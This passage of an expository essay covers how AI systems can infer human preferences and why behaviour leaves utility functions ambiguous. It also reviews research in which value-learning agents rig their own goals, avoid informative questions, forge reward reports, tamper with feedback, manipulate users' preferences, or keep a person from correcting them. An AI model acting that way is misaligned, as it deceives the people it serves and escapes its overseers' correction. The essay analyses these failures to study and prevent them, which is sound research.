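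The other change moves utility between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose that when the resident presses the heating button, the old boiler gives a warm house with probability 0.8 and a cold one otherwise. If a warm house is worth 1 to her and a cold one 0, pressing is worth 0.8 on average. The average is also 0.8 if a warm house after pressing is worth 0 and a cold one 4. Both versions fit her behaviour equally well, although the second implies a very odd desire for the house to be cold after she presses the heating button.

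Recent work describes the ambiguity in the same way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes that R depends only on the state and the action, which rules out moving utility between results. Choice probabilities then depend only on differences between the long-run totals of the actions available in a state, so adding the same amount to each total leaves them unchanged. Every R that fits the behaviour differs from the true one by a shift of this kind. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding theorem, which it credits to work from 2002 and 2021, and stresses that no better estimation method can remove the ambiguity.

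Researchers usually add a normalisation, a condition that picks one utility function R from all those that fit the observed choices. For example, they might set the utility of leaving the thermostat alone to zero in every state. The data don't establish that the resulting R is the right one. If the occupant hates cold nights whether or not she touches the thermostat, leaving it alone has lower utility on those nights than on warmer ones, so the condition is false.

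Other kinds of data can reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short stretches of history, and follows the exponential rule with a known b, her answers fix R for every step that can occur. She has to answer some unusual questions, including comparisons between a single step and no step. If she instead chooses without error between lotteries over whole histories, her choices fix her utility up to a positive affine transformation, as we would expect from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

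### When the ambiguity is harmless

We do not always need to know R exactly. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about R is harmless for a given purpose if any two functions that would produce the same data would also lead to the same result when used for that purpose.

By this test, an assistant can safely learn from a resident who follows the exponential rule if it then runs the same house with the same boiler and discount factor, because all the functions that fit her behaviour rank every policy in the same order. If she always acts optimally instead, the assistant can still work out the best policy, but it generally cannot rank the others. That would matter if it could not find the best policy and had to settle for a merely good one.

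Now suppose the household replaces the boiler with one that works 99% of the time, and that leaving the heating off is worth 0.5. Pressing the button is now worth 0.99 under the ordinary version of the resident's utility function, but only 0.04 under the odd version, in which she values a cold house after pressing. Pressing was the better choice under both versions with the old boiler, but leaving the heating off is now better under the odd one.

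Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some functions that fit the old behaviour come as close as we like to reversing each other's ranking of policies in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference. With γ = 0.9, the shaping terms for keeping the house warm forever added up to zero. With γ = 0.91, they add up to about −1.1, or about −1,100 if Φ for a warm house is 10,000 instead of 10. The original behaviour sets no limit on Φ, so it cannot rule out a function that gives warmth a very low value after a tiny change in γ.

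These worst cases show that a disastrous utility function can fit the data, but they don't show that a sensible method would choose it. Most people would dismiss the idea that the resident hopes for a cold house after pressing the button. They would do so because of what they believe people want, which is an extra assumption.

Economists often need this kind of transfer. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish households' preferences over cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what would happen if the government lowered that tax and raised the tax on petrol. The new-car tax had varied little in the past, so the predictions relied on the inferred preferences. In such a case, the assumptions used to select one utility function can affect the predictions.

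### The cost of a wrong choice model

Real people depart from the exponential rule assumed so far, often systematically. Suppose the resident would rather have the heating off overnight but falls asleep before she can switch it off. With b = 1 and a gap of 2, each such night multiplies the odds in favour of "she wants it on" by e², or about 7.4. After ten nights the odds are about 485 million to one, because the rule treats each night as separate evidence even though she is repeating the same mistake.

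Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the choice model leave the conclusions intact. If the assistant assumes the exponential rule and the resident follows it with a different b, the assistant still ranks all policies correctly, however wrong its b is, because the error only rescales the utility function. Any other error can make the ranking wrong, including treating b as fixed when it changes from one situation to another. Many more errors are harmless if the assistant only needs to find the best policy. The resident then only has to take each action with some positive probability in every state and take the best action most often. The resident who falls asleep does not meet even this weaker condition.

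Skalse and Abate find no such margin for an assistant that assumes perfect choice. For all the usual models, even a very small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can make the inferred function half as far from the truth as any function can be. This is a serious problem in practice because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Much psychological evidence also suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that the weight they give to the future falls steeply at first and then more slowly, rather than by a constant factor.

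A person's beliefs create a similar difficulty. If the resident wrongly thinks that the boiler takes three hours to warm the house, she will switch it on early, and an assistant that assumes she knows the real heating time will infer that she likes the house warm in the afternoon. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model omits something that affects people's choices, the inferred utilities can reflect their beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences.

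Better choice models help us infer what people want. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which more realistic models of human error led to smaller mistakes. They remain cautious, because no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error and there is no general theoretical guarantee that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred utility function.

### Any behaviour fits any utility function

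If the exponential rule is wrong, we cannot infer both the right choice model and the utility function from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her utility function and p is a "planner", a function that turns any utility function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the assistant already knows π completely, so it can predict what she would do in every state.

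The theorem is that for any policy π and any utility function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever utility function it receives.

So the resident's behaviour alone does not rule out any utility function. She may turn the heating up every cold evening because she loves warmth, or because she hates it and is very bad at avoiding it. Watching her in more houses would not help, because π already specifies what she would do in them. The ambiguities that Ng and Russell found are milder, because they are the ones that remain when we know that she chooses well.

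Acting cautiously does not guarantee an assistant low regret either. Its regret is the difference between the utility it could have achieved for the person it helps and the utility it does achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some utility function is at least half the largest possible regret. The person's behaviour cannot rule out that utility function, because it rules out none.

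### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories, and they deal with it by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not rule out the story of a resident who hates warmth but always fails to avoid it, even though the story seems elaborate enough to be excluded. They start with three pairs that fit any policy π and are plainly useless.

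| Planner | Utility function | What it implies about the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Puts out π whatever the utility function | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and acts as she does anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate utility | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, mistakes included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate utility | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | She hates everything she does and always chooses the worst |

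They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is also the idea behind AIXI's prior. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the utility function", turns any program for a fitting pair into a program for π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table consists of π and a few more lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

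For any pair (p, R) that fits, including a realistic one, a pair with the opposite utility function fits equally well. The planner −p reverses the sign of whatever utility function it receives and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel. Its program is at most slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to think that she wants R rather than −R.

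The exponential rule has the same feature. Since b and u appear only as a product, changing the sign of both leaves every choice probability the same. A negative b describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. We rule this out by assuming that b is positive, which we could not learn from her choices.

The proof depends on the programming language. If a language used the single symbol "0" for the true pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. But under a prior that halves with each extra bit, even 20 extra bits reduce a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million. A few lines of code could therefore in principle make a pair much more probable than its twin, with no guarantee that the more probable one would be right.

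The useless pairs have a larger advantage if a realistic account of the resident is much longer than π. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. A realistic pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When psychologists asked people which choice was rational in Allais's lotteries, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This information does not come from π, so it makes the program longer.

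Other measures of simplicity have similar problems, including those that count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the utility function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table but still allow mixtures, such as a resident who wants nothing in half of the possible states and wants to do exactly what she does in the other half.

Some researchers use simplicity to argue against utility functions altogether. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) explains behaviour by the social norms that people have learned, and argues that this is simpler than assuming a utility function and a mechanism that maximises it. Even if this explanation is correct, a theory that only predicts what the resident does gives a heating assistant nothing to improve, which is also the problem with the pair in which she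 wants nothing.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake normative assumptions. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

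One such assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want, which excludes the resident who always chooses the worst option. Another is that people do not value their own button presses for their own sake, which excludes the resident who wants to do exactly what she does. Neither is controversial, and the theorem does not show that controversial assumptions are necessary. But to improve on the resident's choices, an assistant needs to know which are mistakes, and reasonable people can disagree about that. If she plans every autumn to keep the bill down and then turns the heating up every January evening, the plan may express what she wants and the evenings a lack of willpower, or the plan may be self-deception.

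*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related point that asking people directly for their preferences already involves a view of what is worth caring about, because someone has to decide what to ask.

Looking inside a person's head might tell us more about her preferences than watching what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and be judging his hand by the probabilities. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even stronger. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. But human brains have no labelled variables, and even in a program this method only works if the variable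 labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

### Learning people's mistakes from data

Several researchers have tried to weaken the assumptions instead of choosing one fixed rule. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes an attempt to train a neural network to imitate a person's planning, including her biases, while also inferring what she wants. Consistent with the theorem, the method adds assumptions of its own. One is that her planning is close to optimal, so the network starts from a nearly optimal planner and adjusts it to fit her behaviour. Another is that she has the same biases across many different tasks, which the paper calls a very strong assumption. The results suggested that the approach might work but needed better neural networks for planning, and it had not yet been tested with real people.

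The resident who falls asleep shows why the second assumption matters. If she leaves only the heating on overnight, the assistant has no evidence of a general habit of nodding off, as it would if she left the lights and television on too. Even then, it could treat the habit as a mistake only if it already had some reason to think she does not like sleeping with the lights on.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still finding out what she likes. She follows the exponential rule, but applies it to her current estimate of her utility function instead of the true one. Her estimates may be wrong at first, as long as her average error shrinks towards zero over time. This would suit a resident in her first winter in a new house, whose choices in November may be a poor guide to what she will have settled on by March. The approach assumes that she does learn,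 so her later choices deserve more trust. If she is slowly slipping into a bad habit instead, the assistant will learn the habit.

It may also be possible to infer some values from others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. We can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. An assistant could use such inferences to learn how people value outcomes for which it has no behaviour to observe, such as disasters that have never happened. The method still relies on the usual assumption that people choose sensible means to their ends, but applies it to their values as well as their actions.

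*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that a model with more parameters than usual can recover people's social preferences in detail from their choices in economic games. It also claims more generally that we can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself. The experimental result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model includes an assumption about how values lead to choices. The theorem contradicts the general claim if that claim means that choices are enough without such an assumption.

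## When the agent can influence what it learns

A value learner might try to steer itself towards a convenient utility function. In a footnote to *Learning What to Value*, Dewey replies that an agent whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function. The axioms do imply something close to this, namely that the agent's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. If it expects its next observation to raise a probability on average, it should raise that probability now.

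That average depends on how the agent is going to act, however. An agent that follows policy π expects to end up giving a utility function U the probability

P(U | π) = Σ P(h | π) · P₂(U | h),

where the sum runs over all complete histories and P₂ is the value-learning map. For any one policy, the agent's beliefs average out to P(U | π), as the axioms require. But nothing in the axioms makes P(U | π) the same for two different policies, and the agent chooses its policy.

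Suppose the heating assistant may ask the resident once whether she cares more about warmth or about the bill, and its map treats her answer as final. She will say "warmth" with probability 0.9 at bedtime, when she is cold, and with probability 0.3 at her desk, with her bank statement open. Before asking, the assistant should give warmth a probability of 0.9 if it is going to ask at bedtime and 0.3 if it is going to ask at the desk. Both assignments obey the axioms. But the assistant decides when to ask, and if warmth is easier to provide than savings, it will wait until bedtime.

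### Riggable and uninfluenceable maps

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out which maps allow this kind of steering. Their agent learns a "reward function" while already acting on what it has learned. As in an assistance game, the term means a utility function that the agent has to infer. Here, that function is defined over complete histories.

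After a complete history h, let e(h) = Σ P₂(U | h) · U be the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. A map is unriggable if, starting from any history h₀, the sum

Σ P(h | h₀, π) · e(h)

is the same function for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. With an unriggable map the agent can still learn a great deal, but it cannot push the expected result in a direction it prefers. The map that treats the resident's answer as final is riggable.

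Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition. It requires a rule Q(U | ν) that gives the probability of each utility function in each environment ν, such that

P₂(U | h) = Σ Q(U | ν) · w(ν | h),

where w(ν | h) is the agent's probability for environment ν after history h. The agent's actions then affect how much it finds out about its environment, but not which environment it is in or which utility function goes with it.

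The assistant's map would be uninfluenceable if it correctly accounted for the resident's moods. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to her caring more about warmth and 0.5 to her caring more about the bill. At bedtime, she says "warmth" 95% of the time if she cares more about warmth, and 85% of the time if she cares more about the bill. At the desk, the figures are 50% and 10%. Hearing "warmth" at bedtime raises the probability that she cares more about warmth to only 0.53, while hearing the other answer lowers it to 0.25. At the desk, the two answers lead to probabilities of 0.83 and 0.36. Weighted by how likely she is to give each answer, both pairs average 0.5. The assistant therefore gains nothing from choosing a time that favours one answer, and the desk is the better place to ask because her answer there is more informative.

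### Banker or doctor

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the outcome is worth 10 if the child ends up with the banker's utility function B, and 1 if the child ends up with the doctor's utility function D. The map stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

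Suppose first that the child knows the parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, and gives "banker" and "doctor" a probability of one half each. The map is then uninfluenceable. Q assigns B to the family in which both parents would say "banker" and D to the family in which both would say "doctor", and asking either parent reveals which family the child is in.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The expected result is (B + D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the map is unriggable. But it is influenceable. Consider a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, her answer makes B certain under the map. This family is still possible at that point, so Q must give B a probability of 1 in it. If the child asks the father, the same reasoning requires Q to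 give D a probability of 1 in the same family. Q can't do both, so no suitable Q exists. When the parents would disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career, although the child can't tell in advance which career it will be.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The map is now riggable, because asking the mother always produces B and asking the father always produces D. The child learns nothing from either conversation and picks a utility function by choosing which parent to ask. An agent that maximises expected utility will ask the mother.

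### Accepting a sure loss

A small change to the example makes the agent's behaviour plainly irrational. Suppose asking the mother lowers utility by 1, whichever utility function is right. The child can ask her and get 10 − 1 = 9 according to B, or ask the father and get 1 according to D, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have been better according to both utility functions, with 10 instead of 9 by B and 1 instead of 0 by D. The child accepts a certain loss of 1 to end up with the goal that is easier to satisfy.

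Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable map never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some other policy according to every candidate utility function. They also prove that every riggable map is close to producing such a choice. We can always replace the candidates with other utility functions, so that each mixture of candidates becomes the same mixture of their replacements, and the policy the agent ranks best is then certain to do worse than some other policy according to every replacement.

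A riggable map can also make an agent refuse to learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two views. On one, each cake it bakes is worth 1, and on the other, each death it causes is worth 1. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right before it acts. Suppose it already knows that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its map leaves both views at 0.5, so three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids the question and kills three people, because its map changes only when it receives an answer, not when it predicts one.

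An agent may also refuse to ask because it judges its future actions by its present beliefs about utility. Suppose the same agent considers both answers equally likely. It should expect asking to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because it will produce whatever it then knows to be right. But if it evaluates those later actions with its current probabilities, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong warns that a designer can easily make this mistake without noticing. Dewey's formula avoids it by evaluating later actions with the agent's later beliefs.

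### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggable maps prevent sure losses but still allow some strange manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess. On heads, it plays white and its utility is 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its utility is 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two utility functions without changing which side it plays.

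The agent will end up wanting white to win with probability one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the map is unriggable. But if it presses the switch, it will always want its opponent to win. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch and then plays badly.

Armstrong had already identified the loophole in a 2015 paper. He first proposed a condition called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is right. He then noticed that news combining facts and values can get around this condition. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it should make cakes or deaths. It can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Left alone, it will make three of the easier one, worth 1.5 on average. If someone reliable tells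 it that the harder one is right, it will make one of that, worth 1. The agent would therefore rather not hear this news, even though both probabilities stay at 0.5 because it doesn't yet know which is harder.

Armstrong responded by requiring that no action change the expected probabilities given any fact. The chess switch violates this, because once we know the coin lands heads, pressing the switch moves the probability of wanting white to win from 1 to 0. When the fact is a complete description of the environment, this condition comes close to uninfluenceability. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets it, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

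### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable map is unriggable, because the agent's policy cannot affect an average over environments that its actions do not change. The converse is false, as the chess switch and the independent parents show, but Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable map, some uninfluenceable map over a larger set of environments gives the same expected utility function after every complete history. With either map, the agent makes the same predictions about its observations and has the same optimal policies.

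For the child with two independent parents, the matching rule Q assigns 3/2·B − 1/2·D to the family in which both parents say "banker", and an equal mixture of B and D to a family in which they disagree. If the mother says "banker", these two families are equally likely, and their utility functions average to B, as the original map requires. But nobody proposed 3/2·B − 1/2·D as a goal for anyone, and it appears only because the average has to equal B.

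An uninfluenceable map can still be a bad one. The chess map is unriggable, so by the theorem, there is an uninfluenceable map under which pressing the switch is still the best policy. A good map also needs a Q that pairs each environment with a utility function somebody would accept as right for it, and this cannot be checked mathematically.

### What she would have said

The paper's repair works on any map. We choose a default policy and define the right utility function as the one the map would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever utility function somebody will write in the envelope within the hour can write one itself. If we tell it to maximise what somebody would have written had we never switched it on, it can still write its own message, but the message is no longer evidence of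 anything. In symbols, with δ as the default policy,

Q(U | ν) = Σ P(h | δ, ν) · P₂(U | h).

The right-hand side depends on the environment and δ, but not on what the agent actually does, so the new map is uninfluenceable. For the heating assistant, the default might be to ask the resident at her desk on the first of the month. If the assistant asks at bedtime instead, her answer is useful only as evidence of what she would have said at her desk.

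The researchers tested the repair in a three-by-four grid. The agent starts between its parents, one step from the father and two from the mother. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south. Reaching the money gives a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gives a doctor 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent has asked neither parent, the map gives each career a probability of one half. A standard agent used this map directly, while a counterfactual agent used "go straight to the mother" as its default policy. Both learned by trial and error, in 1,000 runs for each set-up. The last two columns score both agents by what the mother says.

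| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent expects | Standard agent gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then walks back for the money. Going straight north would have been better by 0.4 for a banker or a doctor. In the second row, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, but it avoids both and takes the money, which it values at half of 10 minus the cost of a step. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and it pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree.

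This comparison favours the counterfactual agent because its default policy contains the assumption that the mother is right. If the father were the authority, the standard agent would get 5.2 in the third row, while the counterfactual agent would walk further to ask the wrong parent and get about 2.25. The repair stops the agent from choosing which parent to learn from, but someone still has to choose the right one. That choice is a normative assumption, like those an assistant needs to tell a resident's mistakes from her wishes.

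### Paying the agent not to care

Other repairs leave the map alone and change how the agent chooses. Armstrong proposed an agent that has one utility function at a time and switches to another when it receives a signal. Normally such an agent would resist the signal, because its successor will not pursue its current goal. His agent receives compensation for the change. When it switches from u to v, its new utility function is

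v − E(v | it switches) + E(u | it does not switch),

where E is the expected value. Suppose the assistant is pursuing warmth and expects a utility of 8 if it continues, and that it would expect 3 from pursuing savings after a switch. After the switch its utility is savings − 3 + 8, which also averages 8. It has no reason to block the signal or to provoke it. To give the last term a meaning, Armstrong assumes that the signal has a tiny chance of failing permanently, and the agent plans as though this is what will happen.

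This makes the agent very short-sighted. Even if it knows the resident will tell it tomorrow to save money, it will burn a month's fuel tonight for a little extra warmth. Armstrong accepts that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this. The agent also has no reason to keep the signal working, or to give the same switch to any machine it builds. It doesn't ask questions about its goal either, so it loses one of the main benefits of value learning.

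### Forbidding actions that shift the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) kept the uncertain agent but restricted what it may do. "Wireheading" means tampering with the reward signal to receive more reward. Their agent treats reward as evidence about utility. If it receives reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that does not assign r to s.

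That alone does not stop the tampering. After the agent has updated its beliefs, every remaining utility function assigns r to the state it is in, so its expected utility is exactly r. An unrestricted agent of this kind therefore ranks its actions just as a reward maximiser does. The same thing happens in a household version of their chessboard example, where an assistant controls the heating. The resident mainly wants warmth with probability 2/3 and savings with probability 1/3. Turning the heating off is worth −1 if she mainly wants warmth and 1 if she mainly wants savings, while leaving it on is worth 0 in both cases. She reports her satisfaction through an app, which the assistant can tamper with. If it turns the heating off and forges a report of 1, only the savings hypothesis fits the report, so the assistant becomes certain of that hypothesis and the plan scores 1.

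The restriction compares two predictions of the reward in each state. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r. C(r | s) is the probability that an honest signal would be r, given what the agent now believes about utility. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal in every state the action might lead to. With the forged report, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Turning the heating off without forging the report scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the assistant leaves it on.

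Everitt and Hutter prove that, for any action the rule permits, the agent's expected later belief in each utility function equals its current belief. The value of the action then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

which sums over states and utility functions and leaves the reward out entirely. The agent still learns from an honest reward once it arrives, but it has nothing to gain from arranging a dishonest one. In a toy simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose to corrupt its signal. The restricted agent kept to the permitted actions, which under most settings included only those that left the signal intact.

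The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave extending it to a lifetime of actions for future work. The proof also requires B and C to agree whenever the signal is uncorrupted, and they suggest calibrating the two in a few situations where the designers are sure that nobody has tampered with anything. Even then, the rule removes only the agent's motive to corrupt the signal, which could still be corrupted by accident or by someone else.

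### Influence in systems that learn from people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model's own responses affect what it learns. People compare pairs of these responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the first model towards responses that the second scores highly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a comparison records which response was better but not why. If the model's best responses share an unwanted feature, the second model learns to give higher scores to responses with that feature.

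To test this, they trained a model whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI" when a prompt included the phrase "can you". A second language model then ranked its responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred response contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. Between responses with similar content, the second model preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time. After further training, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses, with no further training of the model, raised it from 20% to 60%. The same selection method also amplified responses that promoted brands or sexism, or that expressed a wish for self-preservation.

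The reward model here depended on the policy that produced its data, much as the child's career depended on which parent the child asked. But the researchers had built in the link between quality and the word, so the model was not planning to influence anything. A corrupted reward model was also not the only cause. The word became more common even when the researchers selected responses with independent reward models that had no bias towards it, because the better responses still contained it. When they removed the link with quality, the effect disappeared. Hahm and colleagues found no existing remedy that solved the problem without making the responses worse.

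Recommender systems can have a more direct incentive to change what users want, because they collect their reward from users as they go. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until a system exposes him to them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, but each later one scores 100 by his new standards. A system that adds up these scores over more than two steps gets the highest total by converting him.

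One way to weaken such incentives is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to optimize only for the immediate result of each action and an overseer's approval of it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, because its actions can affect them and they count towards its total reward. *MONA* proves that its agent has this incentive only for the current step. The overseer must then supply the foresight, and the agent can still gain by influencing the approval. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

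### Deciding in advance what counts as evidence

All the repairs require the designers to decide in advance what the agent may learn from. The counterfactual agent needs a default policy, Armstrong's indifferent agent needs a list of legitimate signals, and Everitt and Hutter's agent needs a prior over utility functions that matches its predictions of honest reward. Even "ask a parent" needs definitions of "ask" and "parent" that a machine can apply, and Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

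Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a map while the agent is running, the map will almost certainly be riggable. Suppose the resident discovers in February that the assistant has been misreading her late-night button presses. If she can correct the map, the assistant can influence whether she does, for example by keeping the house so comfortable that she never looks into the problem. If she can't, the assistant will go on misreading her. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

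Other researchers give more weight to the need for correction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that settling on a final reward function before the agent has seen its environment is clearly suboptimal, and that the agent should keep updating it by interacting with its designer. This makes the initial reward function less important, but it also gives the agent continuing access to the person whose feedback defines its goal.

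Fixing the evidence early causes another problem when the person changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what a user named Charlie wants, then optimises for it over many conversations. Nothing he says later can alter its goal, so it has no reason to manipulate him into wanting something easier to satisfy. But if Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

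## Whether there is a fixed utility function to learn

If Charlie later came to question his unhealthy patterns of thought, he might be discovering what he had wanted all along, which would mean the chatbot was wrong about him from the start. Or he might be starting to want something new, which would mean the chatbot had been right about him until then. The designers of a value-learning map have to assume that something makes one utility function right. A belief that the house is well insulated is true if there is insulation in the walls, but it is less obvious what would make it true that a resident prefers a cool bedroom if she has never slept in one.

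### Feelings as evidence

People often talk as if they could be mistaken about their values. The resident might say she thought she wanted the house at 21 degrees until she spent a winter at that temperature. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* takes such remarks literally. It proposes that a person's brain treats its own reward signals, such as pleasure and disgust, as evidence about what she values, and updates its beliefs about her values much as it updates any other belief. Everitt and Hutter's agent also treats reward as evidence about values.

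Suppose a man tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. He assigns a probability of 0.5 to really disliking them and, independently, 0.5 to having an inborn aversion to insects, either of which would be enough to disgust him. The disgust raises the probability that he really dislikes them to 2/3. If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the aversion already accounts for the disgust. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and we would expect it if people learn about their values as they learn about other things.

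The post compares these values to an imaginary object in a computer-generated video and does not claim that they exist physically. Viewers can notice a scratch on the object and predict that the scratch will still be there a minute later, because "one object, seen from several angles" is a compact description of the images. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes her reward signals. The post accepts that people's signals might not fit any such description, in which case their beliefs about their values would not refer to anything.

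We can tell whether someone has discovered her values or changed them by checking whether one valuation describes all her feelings. Suppose the boiler breaks and the resident finds that she is happy at 17 degrees. If she was also comfortable on earlier cool days without noticing, one valuation is enough, and she has corrected a belief about her own values. If 17 degrees used to make her miserable and stopped doing so when she became pregnant, two valuations describe her feelings better, and her values have changed.

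One critic of the idea describes a man who is embarrassed by what he considered life's highest purpose as a teenager. The critic says the man's values changed as he matured, and sees no need for a deeper value that was there all along. Likewise, someone disappointed by a new food has learned about the food, not about himself. The test can accommodate the teenager because it depends on how he felt at the time. If pursuing that purpose thrilled him, then his values did change, as the critic says, but if it bored him even then, he was mistaken about what he valued.

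But the answer also depends on how much we include in one valuation. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes an experiment in which salt-deprived rats began to want it before they had tasted it in that state. We could say that their values changed, or that they had always valued having the right amount of salt in their bodies. By adding enough conditions, we could describe any change as a single valuation. By the post's standard, we would choose the more compact description, but what counts as compact depends partly on the language we use, as Armstrong and Mindermann's work showed.

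It is also unclear which signals to trust. The post compares a drug rush to a fault in a television, which tells us nothing about the object on the screen, but some drug users would say they love the drug. A singer who finds singing meaningless while she is ill could blame the illness, or she could conclude that she values singing only when she is well. The account's defenders reply that the temperature of a gas is a useful quantity even though we cannot infer it exactly from the speed of every particle. The comparison is weak, because the uncertainty about temperature shrinks as the number of particles grows, while two people could know every feeling the singer ever had and still disagree about what she values.

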